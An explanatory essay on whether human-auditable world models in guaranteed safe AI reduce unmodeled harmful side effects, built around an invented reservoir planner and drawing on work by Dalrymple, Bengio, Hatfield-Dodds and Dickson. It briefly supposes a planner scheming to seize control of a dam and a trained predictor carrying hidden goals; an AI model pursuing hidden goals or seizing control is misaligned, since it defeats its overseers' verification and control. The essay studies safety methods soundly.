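# Human-auditable world models and unmodeled side effects

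## What makes a side effect unmodeled

A planner is a system that chooses actions by their predicted consequences. The predictions come from a world model, which is a description, usually mathematical, of what follows from each action. Several proposals for safe AI would give the planner a world model that people can read and check, so that they can find harmful consequences before anyone acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one such framework, called guaranteed safe AI. But people can check only the consequences that the model predicts. A side effect is a consequence that is not part of the task's goal. An unmodeled harm is a harmful side effect that the world model cannot predict because something is missing from it.

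### A planner that runs a reservoir

Take an invented example. A planner runs a reservoir behind a hydroelectric dam, with a town further down the valley. Each day it sets the amount of water to let out. Its world model contains four quantities: the water level in the lake, the release rate, the flow in the river downstream and the power output. The core of such a model is bookkeeping. Ahmad and Hossain (2020), in *Realizing ecosystem-safe hydropower from dams*, write it for a real dam as

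Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + δ(Iₜ − Lₜ − Rₜ)

where S is the water in storage on day t, I the inflow, L the losses, R the release, and δ a constant that converts flow rates into daily volumes. Further equations turn storage into a level, and level and release into power.

The planner's goal is to generate power. To protect the town, the operators add a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it requires only that the downstream flow stay below 400 cubic metres per second. Before the gates move, each plan is examined by a verifier, a procedure that proves or bounds how far a plan meets the specification. The specification can use only the model's variables, and the verifier's result holds relative to the model. A proof that the town will stay dry therefore assumes that the model's equations are right.

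Two things are missing from this model, and one is water temperature. In summer a deep lake forms a warm layer above a cold one. The turbine intakes usually sit in the cold layer, so generating power chills the river, which can kill fish. Michie, Thiem and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of cold shock on freshwater fish larvae and early-stage juveniles*, moved young Australian river fish from water at 23 °C into colder tanks, with about 15 fish in each treatment. At 17 days old, every silver perch died within two minutes when the drop was 6 °C or more, while only about a third of the Murray cod died even at a drop of 10 °C. *Can the impacts of cold-water pollution on fish be mitigated* reports that the drop below real dams can reach 16 °C and the effects can extend 350 km downstream.

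This omission occurs in practice. Ahmad and Hossain list flood control, hydropower, water supply and irrigation as the traditional concerns of dam design and management, and in 2020 they knew of no published optimization of reservoir operations that included downstream temperature as a constraint. By then, operations at the dam they studied, Detroit Dam in Oregon, had shifted the river's warmest weeks from July and August to September and October.

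The hillside above the lake is also missing from the model's equations. If the hillside gives way, rock slides into the water, the level jumps and a wave may go over the dam.

### Omitted effects and omitted causes

Temperature is an omitted effect, meaning that the planner's actions change it but the model leaves it out. The landslide is also missing from the model, but it is an omitted cause because it influences quantities the model does contain. This difference is important when comparing predictions with measurements to find what the model omits.

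In causal modelling, a structural equation model gives each quantity an equation, Xᵢ = fᵢ(X, Eᵢ), which computes it from other quantities and an outside term Eᵢ that varies at random. An action is an intervention that replaces one equation with a fixed value, as when an operator sets the release rate to 300. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives conditions under which a smaller model agrees with a larger one about the effects of every intervention. By one of its theorems, modellers can drop a childless variable, meaning one that appears in no other variable's equation, without changing the predictions for any of the remaining variables.

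In the reservoir, temperature affects the fish but not the level, the flow or the power. A model that omits temperature therefore predicts those three quantities exactly as well as one that includes it. Even fifty years of perfect agreement with the river gauges would not reveal that the fish were dying. To discover the harm, someone has to think of temperature or count the fish.

A model's outside terms, by contrast, can account for an omitted cause. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* describes these terms as representing the variables that modellers did not include. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a variable on which nobody intervenes can be removed from a model without loops, with its influence passing into the rest of the model. An accurate model of the reservoir can therefore leave out the hillside and give the water level a small daily chance of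 a very large jump. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but if the engineers fitted the random term to thirty quiet years, their own model will not include the jump. An omitted cause that acts often will produce forecasting errors, which a careful auditor may notice, but if it acts rarely, the first visible error may be the disaster.

Some events are both side effects of a plan and threats to its goal. In 1963, a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in northern Italy, and about 2,000 people died. *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013) records that the slope began to move faster in July 1962, as the operators raised the lake from 660 to 685 metres above sea level. A planner that fills such a lake to generate power may be changing the odds of the slide that will empty it.

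### Four failures

Safety engineers have met this problem before. In their terms, a controller's representation of the thing it controls is a "process model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a standard method of hazard analysis to AI and lists an "incomplete process model" among the causes of unsafe control actions. But "incomplete" covers several defects, and an audit that catches one may miss another.

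The simplest defect is a missing variable, such as temperature. Sometimes the variable is present but too coarse. The reservoir model has a single release rate, yet water can leave through the deep turbine intakes or over the spillway from the warm surface, so two plans with the same total release can affect the fish quite differently. Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical parallel. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials gave contradictory results because the total is the sum of two types of cholesterol with opposite effects, a problem that measuring the total more carefully would not have fixed.

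A missing causal link is harder to spot, because the model contains every variable an auditor might look for. Suppose the reservoir model computes downstream flow only from the release rate that the planner sets. But once the lake reaches the crest of the spillway, water spills over regardless of that rate. The model includes both lake level and downstream flow, with no link between them. The verifier therefore approves a plan that keeps the lake full, and a wet week then causes a flood in the town, a harm the specification forbids.

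Competent modellers leave links out on purpose. Ahmad and Hossain held the water level just below Detroit Dam constant at 1,200 feet, its ten-year average, because it varies too little with the discharge to alter power production significantly. They also ignored evaporation and seepage because their model works in daily steps. These choices are sensible and the paper states them openly, but they might be mistakes at another dam or over a whole summer.

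A side effect can be unmodeled because a model is used outside its operating domain, the stated conditions under which it is claimed to hold. In 1961 SADE, the company that built the Vajont dam, commissioned a physical scale model of the lake to test the effects of a landslide. The engineers assumed two successive slides of 20 to 40 million cubic metres each, with the lake at 680 or 720 metres. The worst case displaced about 20,000 cubic metres of water, and they judged from the results that a lake level of 700 metres was precautionary. The slope came down in a single slide of about 270 million cubic metres and pushed some 30 million cubic metres of water over the dam. The lake level was within the tested range, since the engineers had been lowering it from 710 metres towards 695, but the slide was much larger than those they had tested. In February 1961 the consultant Leopold Müller had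 estimated the unstable mass at about 200 million cubic metres, but he concluded that it had split into parts that would fall at different times.

A system can also end up outside its domain because its own use changes the world around it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may no longer predict the car's safety once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment based on consequences requires anticipating how an action changes the world around it, which is difficult in a society full of feedback loops and tipping points.

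The last failure is a harm that is modeled but not forbidden. If the reservoir engineers add temperature to the model, it might predict a drop of 8 °C under the August plan. But if the specification still mentions only flooding, the verifier will approve the plan and the young fish will die. The fault lies in the specification rather than the model, so this is not an unmodeled harm.

Ahmad and Hossain had to make both repairs at Detroit Dam. They first fitted a regression that predicts the difference between upstream and downstream temperature (ΔT) from the releases, the power generated, the lake's elevation, the inflow, the air temperature and the month. Then they added a constraint, ΔT_min ≤ ΔT ≤ ΔT_max, and tried allowances from 1 to 6 °C. The regression alone would not have changed how the dam ran, and the constraint depended on the regression's prediction of ΔT. The regression explained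 64 per cent of the variance in ΔT over the three years they kept for testing, leaving 36 per cent unmodeled.

Gaps in the model and gaps in the specification also reinforce each other. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model include the detail that the specification and the context of use require, which is reasonable because nobody could build a complete model of the world. But if the specification covers only flooding, the modellers have little reason to think about temperature.

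### Negative side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the closest existing account. It defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. Its examples include a self-driving car that was carefully tested around pedestrians but soaks them by driving through puddles at full speed, and a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust.

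Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about side effects in advance. The effects are inherently hard to identify beforehand, the deployment environment may differ from the training environment, and users have preferences that designers find hard to learn or encode. The first reason roughly matches missing variables and missing links, and the second matches use outside the operating domain. The third belongs at least partly to the specification. For example, an agent may observe that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable, so the effect is modeled but not forbidden. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat all three as incomplete knowledge. When judging audits, it is useful to keep the specification separate, because checking whether a model predicts a scratch and deciding whether scratches matter are different jobs, perhaps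 for different people.

Incomplete models can be traced to two old problems in AI planning. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to have its usual result, which largely explains why models omit causes. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's indirect consequences, which largely explains why models omit effects.

Their taxonomy sorts side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether the effect always follows or only sometimes), observability and exclusivity (whether the effect prevents the agent from finishing its task). Of the reservoir's two omissions, cold releases recur every summer and almost always follow from the use of deep intakes, while a landslide is rare and a matter of chance. How avoidable the cold releases are depends on the weather. Ahmad and Hossain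 found that it was possible in wet years to meet strict temperature limits and still generate substantial power, but difficult in dry years.

Observability and exclusivity are the properties most relevant to auditing. Killing fish does not interrupt power generation, and Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time. Telling the planner to disturb the world as little as possible is not enough. Several of the methods they survey penalize an agent for deviating from a baseline state, but they measure deviation only in the features the agent represents, so an agent whose model omits temperature is not penalized for making a river 10 °C too cold.

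### Legible, auditable, audited, verified

Writers describe world models as legible, auditable or audited, and these terms mean different things. A model is legible if people can read it. For example, an engineer can see from the water-balance equation that water in storage equals yesterday's water plus what came in, minus what went out. A model is auditable if people can check it systematically. For the water-balance model, they would need the equation, the gauge records, the fitted constants and a list of simplifications, such as the fixed water level below the dam. A model is audited once somebody has checked it, for example a hydrologist who spends three weeks recomputing the constants from the records and signs a report. Dalrymple and colleagues give models "fully audited by human domain experts" a separate level on their scale.

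"Verified" usually describes a plan. The August plan is verified when the verifier has proved that, according to the equations, the flow past the town stays under its limit. People sometimes make the much stronger claim that the model itself is verified, by which Dalrymple and colleagues mean that it has been proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Nobody has such a proof for a river valley. Even if the invented reservoir's model were legible, auditable and audited, and its plan were verified, carrying out the plan could still kill every young perch for miles.

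A human audit should therefore be judged by whether it shrinks the set of unmodeled harms, and by how much. Let H be all the harmful side effects the planner could cause, and P the ones its model can predict. The unmodeled harms are those in H but not in P. An audit that leads the engineers to add temperature to the model adds one harm to P and raises the model's coverage, which is the share of important consequences it represents. Each harm needs a weight for its likelihood and severity, since a landslide that drowns a town matters more than a great many smaller omissions. Anyone who could list everything in H would already know what the model lacks, so evidence about what an audit achieves has to come from something other than a complete list.

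## The case that auditing narrows the set of unmodeled harms

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the fullest case for auditing. It argues that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people see and dispute those assumptions. It does not claim that auditors will find everything a model leaves out. Whether auditing reduces unmodeled harms depends on how the framework uses the model and on who gets to read it.

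### From a proposed action to a certificate

Nobody has to trust the planner in this framework. It may be a neural network that no one understands, as long as no plan takes effect without the verifier's approval.

At the reservoir, the planner might propose a policy for August, written π, which picks each day's release from the gauge readings and releases so far. The world model, m, takes the current state of the lake and river together with a release, and returns what may follow. In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues,

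m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The 𝒫 means that the model may return a set of distributions instead of a single one, which helps when the engineers cannot settle on a number. If they know only that the chance of heavy rain tomorrow lies between 5 and 10 per cent, the model can return a distribution for every value in that range.

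The safety specification, ψ, gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 relative to the model. Here the score is the lowest probability, across all the distributions the model allows, that the flow past the town stays below 400 cubic metres per second throughout August. The verifier computes or bounds this score. If the operators require at least 0.9999, and the verifier proves that the score lies between 0.99995 and 1, the policy passes and the gates may move. The proof serves as a certificate that people who trust neither the planner nor the power company can check. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one.

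The framework sets three conditions. The specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee relative to the model. To limit omissions, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err towards too wide a range of outcomes.

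The condition applies only to what is relevant to the specification, so it is much weaker than a ban on unmodeled harms. If the specification is about flooding, the engineers have to model the hillside and the spillway, but not temperature. The condition therefore covers omitted causes of anything the specification mentions, but it covers an omitted effect only if somebody has thought to specify it.

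The verifier cannot check this third condition either. An appendix to the paper restates the definition mathematically, using a policy, a model, a specification and a verifier whose output falls in a permissible range, but omits the third condition. That condition compares the model with the world, while the mathematics only relates the four objects to one another. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read), but even a level 10 verifier leaves people to judge the model itself.

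### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it. The reservoir examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | World model | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | A network that imitates past operators |
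| 1 | A black-box simulator that learns from data | A network that predicts gauge readings from releases |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models that humans have made | A generator of candidate river models, which hydrologists compare with the published ones |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human domain experts have fully audited | The water-balance model, after experts have gone through it |
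| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A river model with a proof from fluid dynamics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | A guarantee that needs no facts about the river |

At level 2, people check from the outside, by taking a model from the scientific literature and asking whether the generator gives it enough credence. If biologists have published models in which deep releases chill a river, and the generator treats them as nearly impossible, the testers have found an omission. But they can find an omission only if somebody has published the missing model and they think to look it up.

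Experts first audit the model itself at level 3. The paper does not define a full audit or specify how many experts it needs or which fields they should come from. Three hydrologists could check every equation in the reservoir model, find them all correct and call the model fully audited.

The two highest levels rely less on expert judgment, but they are unattainable for most of what matters in a river valley. No guarantee against flooding can reach level 5, because in some possible world it rains hard enough to flood the town whatever the dam does. But one system can mix levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stronger models for the engineered parts of a system and weaker ones for its interactions with society. The power company could demand more rigour in modelling its gates and gauges than in modelling the fish.

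### Who writes the model

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings that they know or can control, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle physics. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, writing a model by hand is likely to give the best understanding of its assumptions and of where they stop holding. They place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous, since they describe level 4 as requiring a formal proof from physics. A hand-written reservoir model would reach level 3 at most, and only after an audit.

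They also concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate models of very complex systems by hand, such as human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems. A river with fish in it is one such ecosystem. Predicting how cold the released water will be is fairly easy, but predicting how a cold summer affects everything living in the river is much harder.

A language model could instead write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random draws. Each run produces one possible history, and many runs together give probabilities. A program for the reservoir might draw each day's inflow from a distribution for the month, update the storage, and compute the level, flow and power. A hydrologist who reads the inflow line can object that it treats each wet day as independent, although storms often last several days. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs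 to be readable by default if the language models learned from code that people wrote. They think predictive accuracy will be one of the main difficulties. They put such a program at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

The remaining route is to infer the model from data. Many machine-learning methods can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. In theory, Bayesian induction avoids this by keeping a probability distribution over many candidate models. Exact calculation is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it. One method trains a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data. Another keeps many candidate programs and reweights them as observations arrive. To help human inspectors, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be translated into natural language and back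 with little error, which would let a biologist who cannot read code still read the theory.

### Many theories at once

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has developed this last route into a proposal of his own, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system with two parts and no goals. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over them. For an action a and data D, the probability of harm is

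P(harm | a, D) = Σ_τ P(harm | a, τ) · P(τ | D)

where τ runs over the theories. Each theory's weight, P(τ | D), is proportional to how well it fits the data times a prior probability that falls exponentially with the theory's length.

Averaging over theories protects against harms that a single model may leave out. Suppose two theories of the river fit the records equally well. Under the first, the August plan kills the young perch with probability 0.9, and under the second it does them no harm. Ordinary training may settle on the second theory even though the records don't favor it. The average probability of harm is 0.45, which would stop the plan under any sensible threshold. *Superintelligent Agents* applies the same caution to the specification. If the operators write only that the dam must not harm the river, a guardrail would reject any plan that is too likely to violate some plausible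 reading of those words.

This works only if at least one theory that includes the harm has some weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. The paper proposes giving the system every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis. The system might still miss theories that nobody has thought of, but it would not miss one just because the modellers hadn't read about it. This is an advantage over an audit by three hydrologists. Biologists have studied cold releases for years, and the reservoir model omits temperature only because its builders were thinking about water levels.

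More data may not repair an omission from a world model if the data don't bear on what was omitted. Suppose the theory that cold releases kill fish takes ten more bits to write down than the theory that they don't. If each bit halves the prior, the longer theory starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. Both predict the river gauges equally well, so no amount of gauge data changes that ratio. Now suppose biologists survey the river in four Augusts and find dead fish each time. The longer theory gave this a 90 per cent chance each year, and the shorter one gave it 5 per cent. The ratio rises by a factor of 18⁴, or about 105,000, making the longer theory roughly a hundred times as probable as the shorter one.

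The theorems behind the approach have the same limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) states that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, the posterior weights converge on the true theory if the prior gives it some weight and all the theories are distinct distributions. Two theories that differ only about fish are not distinct if the data come only from river gauges, so the guarantee doesn't cover omitted effects until somebody measures them.

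In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). By July 2026 the design looked rather different. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) centres it on a single Predictor that learns to estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. A thermometer reading is recorded as a fact, while a power company's brochure saying its river is healthy is recorded only as something the company said. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too far above the probability if no answer were given.

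The 2026 design changes what an auditor can read. The 2025 design had a separate world model from which people could extract causal theories to inspect. In the 2026 version, causal models define the probabilities that the Predictor should approximate, but the Predictor itself is largely a neural network. People can read the surrounding code, which controls what is released, and the statements that a component named the Explainer proposes on the way to an answer. LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". But an explanation of one answer doesn't show everything in the model. An expert who reads why the August plan will not flood the town would have no reason to come across fish, which have no bearing on floods, unless somebody asked about them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in any statement.

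Bengio and colleagues' main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. It shows that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by a factor for how far training could concentrate on them. They measure safety against the best inference from the available data, not against the truth. The argument does not cover mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, and they say their theorems do not settle whether there is enough data to recognize the relevant hazards. If nobody had connected cold releases with dead fish, a Predictor that missed the link would be making such a mistake.

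Much of the system also remains to be built. The step that separates facts from claims has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments rather than reporting results. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio in April 2026, said that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

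### Why explicit assumptions should help

The argument for explicit world models starts from the premise that other safety methods also depend on assumptions about the world. A company that tests its planner assumes that the test conditions resemble those the planner will meet later. A company that trains a network on past decisions assumes that the past is a good guide. Formal proofs rely on assumptions too. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" whose safety proofs people would check with non-AI methods, and it accepts that any proof of safety properties depends on the world and therefore needs a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a world model makes explicit the assumptions that other methods leave unstated, without adding a new dependence on assumptions.

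The paper uses this to answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that if nobody can model the river well enough to guarantee a flow limit, then presumably nobody can guarantee that limit by any other method. This is a good reply about guarantees, but it does not show that an explicit model omits less. A trial release on the real river affects real fish whether or not anyone has modelled them, and a passing angler may notice the harm. Testing has an advantage over modelling in that respect, and the paper recommends using both.

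Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably, and that if an AI can be that powerful, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible for deliberate harm, because a planner that schemes to seize control of a dam has to predict events well. It is less convincing for side effects, because a planner can kill every fish in the valley without being able to predict that any of them will die.

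The stronger argument for auditing is that it lets outsiders look for omissions. In industries that use probabilistic safety assessment, a developer has to state every assumption needed to show that a system meets the required risk threshold, and regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. The people who build a model are poorly placed to notice what it leaves out. If the reservoir engineers had thought of temperature, they would probably have included it. Someone with different training has a better chance of noticing, if the assumptions are written down. For example, Ahmad and Hossain stated in their paper on Detroit Dam that they ignored evaporation, so a reader who runs a shallow lake in a hot country can object to that assumption. The argument does not establish whether, or how often, outsiders notice such omissions,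 which is an empirical question.

Corrections can also accumulate. The framework keeps the world model separate from the planner, so the company can buy a new planner and check its plans against the corrected model from the first day. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that once good specifications and verification methods exist, checking another system should take little effort, whereas a thorough set of tests takes roughly the same effort each time.

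But a correction may not last. According to the paper, using a more abstract model can make verification more tractable but somewhat less accurate. An engineer whose verifier takes a week to run will look for variables to remove, and a variable unrelated to floods is an obvious candidate. Only their records could show whether audited models improve over the years or lose what earlier auditors added.

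The model does not have to predict everything, and its predictions can be imprecise as long as they are true. This reduces the demand on experts. A biologist who cannot calculate the temperature of the released water may still be confident that it will never be more than 15 °C colder than the river. She can contribute that bound, and the verifier can use it.

Explicit models help auditors most in finding missing links and coarse variables, and less in finding quantities that are missing altogether. Supporters of these models overstate the advantage when they argue that a black box gives an auditor nowhere to look for an omission. Even a neural simulator has a list of inputs and outputs, and an auditor can see that temperature is not on it. But the auditor cannot see how the network gets from one to the other. In a written model, a hydrologist can find the equation for downstream flow and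 notice that it leaves out the lake level, or that a single release rate stands for water from two different depths. The same faults in a network lie somewhere among millions of unlabelled numbers.

This argument assumes that people can build models that are both readable and accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same point with Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code while strong play takes a large neural network. These examples somewhat favor the claim, because people invented the rules of both games, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for something like a river. *Superintelligent Agents* also cites the laws of physics, which take few symbols to state, but it concedes that exact predictions from them are intractable for anything as large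 as a collection of molecules. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "ultimately an empirical question" whether readable world models or readable policies are easier to create in a given domain.

### A fisheries biologist reads the reservoir model

Suppose the power company asks a fisheries biologist to review its four-variable model. The framework doesn't require this, and because the specification is about flooding, the company might well have asked only hydrologists.

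The biologist has no opinion on the water balance, but she notices that none of the listed variables (lake level, release rate, downstream flow and power output) describes the condition of the water. She asks how deep the turbine intakes are, and the engineers tell her they are at forty metres. In August the water at that depth is 10 °C, while the surface is 24 °C and the river would naturally be 22 °C. It is an empirical question whether a real biologist would ask about intake depth when she is busy and has a hundred variables to read instead of four.

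She proposes an equation for the temperature of the water that leaves the dam:

T_out = (q_t · T_deep + q_s · T_surface) / (q_t + q_s)

where q_t is the flow through the turbines and q_s the flow over the spillway. To use it, the engineers have to split their single release rate in two. They then find that the planner does not set q_s directly, because it depends on how far the lake stands above the spillway's crest. A hydrologist writes an equation for that and corrects the downstream flow to q_t + q_s. The model now has the link it lacked between the lake level and the flow past the town, though the biologist was not looking for it. The example is invented, so it is no evidence that audits usually turn up such extras, but it does show how a correction in one place can expose a fault in another.

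The operators also add temperature to the specification and allow a drop of at most 4 °C, less than the 6 °C that killed every young silver perch in the laboratory. The verifier now rejects the original August plan, which sends all the water through the turbines and chills the river by 12 °C. To keep T_out at 18 °C or above, the planner can send at most three-sevenths of the water (about 43 per cent) through the turbines. The rest generates no power. The company may well dispute the 4 °C limit, which everyone can now see in the specification.

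The new equation could also be wrong. It assumes that the two flows mix completely and that each comes from a layer with a single temperature, and only thermometers in the river can confirm that.

If the equation is good enough to predict the harm, and nobody deletes another variable to make room for it, it follows logically that the set of unmodeled harms has become smaller. How much smaller depends on the river. For example, deep water in a layered lake is often low in oxygen as well as cold, and the revised model has no variable for oxygen.

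## The case that auditing only moves the omissions elsewhere

The biologist who added temperature to the reservoir model did not think of oxygen. Suppose nobody else at the power company does either. The auditors sign their report, the verifier approves a plan that keeps the released water within 4 °C of the river, and the fish suffocate. The case against auditing generalizes from failures like this one:

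1. A proof that a plan is safe holds only relative to the world model.
2. Auditors judge the model by comparing it with what they already believe about the world.
3. So an audit cannot reveal a harm that neither the model nor the auditors represent.
4. A plan that causes such a harm passes, as it would have without the audit, but now it has a certificate.

The conclusion is that the audit has only moved the omission from the model to the auditors' assumptions. Nobody disputes the first step, since Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees that way. People disagree about whether auditors are as limited as the second step implies, and about how much follows from the fourth.

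### "Just moved it around a bit"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives a short version of the argument in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomized inputs, and says he likes formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods. He sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties that should always hold, to a system's specification, to its implementation, to the real world. A proof can connect the first three, which people can write down formally, but he says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

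Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. At the reservoir, the company might invite the biologist to a meeting and ask what the dam could do to the river. She seems more likely to mention oxygen then than when she is reading equations about water levels. But a list of worries, too, includes only what the participants think of, and nobody at a meeting can work out in their head whether turbine flow and spill together will exceed 400 cubic metres per second in a wet week. The company could do both and use the list to write the specification. If it can do only one, the choice depends on which finds more omissions per hour, and Hatfield-Dodds gives no figures on that.

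Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions. This applies to threat modelling too, but it shows only that auditing is no worse than other methods. If they all move the omissions around, auditing may still fail to reduce the harms.

Moving an omission can still be worthwhile if it ends up somewhere safer. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which he understands as requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that they did not propose this. Under their proposal, a body such as a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

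Auditing does move the hard question from the machine to the board, but the board can spend months on a sequence of actions and reject any it does not understand. The machine then refuses every sequence the board has not approved, so the only omissions that can still hurt anyone are those the board missed in sequences it approved. The machine also refuses many useful sequences. A power company could do something similar by allowing only water release schedules already used on the river while biologists were counting the fish.

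Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted, later criticised the framework in a comment on a defence of it. He complained that its advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but current or near-future AI in general when discussing why the framework matters, though he acknowledged that these are often different people. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. The difference in scope is important for omissions because auditors can hope to know most of what matters about a set of sluice gates, but not about everything a general-purpose AI might do.

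### What the proof about the Mars lander covered

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing to show how much a proof about symbols leaves out. Before the landing, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the total risk to two kinds of software failure. Perfect verification of the software would therefore leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

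These figures also count against the claim that verification achieves nothing. If 50 missions in 100 fail and software causes a fifth of the failures, removing those failures saves up to ten missions. The other 40 failures would have happened anyway, so the proof did not move them from the software to other parts of the mission. But the example covers only code, and an audit of a world model would have to deal with the other 80 per cent of failures, whose causes include the atmosphere and the hardware.

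Dickson argues that no engineered physical system has a proof of the kind the framework promises. Because such proofs would be very valuable, he takes their absence as a reason to doubt they are practical. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro answers that this underestimates ordinary engineering. The world has about five million bridges, some centuries old, and engineers build new ones with confidence because they have good equations and know where those equations hold.

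But Omohundro also brings up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and drifted into one of its piers, and the collapse killed six people. He asks whether the designers in the 1970s could have anticipated a collision on such a busy shipping route. An auditor who checks the traffic loads, the wind and the strength of the steel will not find this danger unless somebody has listed ships among the things that can hit a pier. A harbour pilot would probably have thought of it quickly. Whether the example supports the critics or auditing therefore depends on whether the auditors are all structural engineers.

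Dickson also argues that even if the proof is correct, a buyer has to know that her machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden defects or backdoors. He thinks this would take continuous physical inspection. Defenders of the framework reply that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system. A signature would not show that a gate at the reservoir had rusted half shut, however, and the defenders accept that people would also have to trust the hardware.

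### Threats that are too complex to model

Dickson next argues that most of the gravest threats are too complex to model. He says the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had about two billion atoms and was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial condition. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

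One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a much stronger claim than the framework makes. The reader argued that checking a narrower property, such as whether a synthesizer can make certain known pathogens, doesn't require simulating a whole body. The objection is partly right. Dickson writes as if advocates were promising failure rates of zero, whereas the framework asks for a bound on the probability of failure. But he also quotes the guaranteed safe AI paper's broad aim of keeping the "risk of harmful applications" of a sequence below a bound. Narrowing that aim to certain known pathogens makes it feasible by leaving out all the others. A list of forbidden sequences, unlike a list of permitted ones, lets through any harmful sequence that nobody thought to include.

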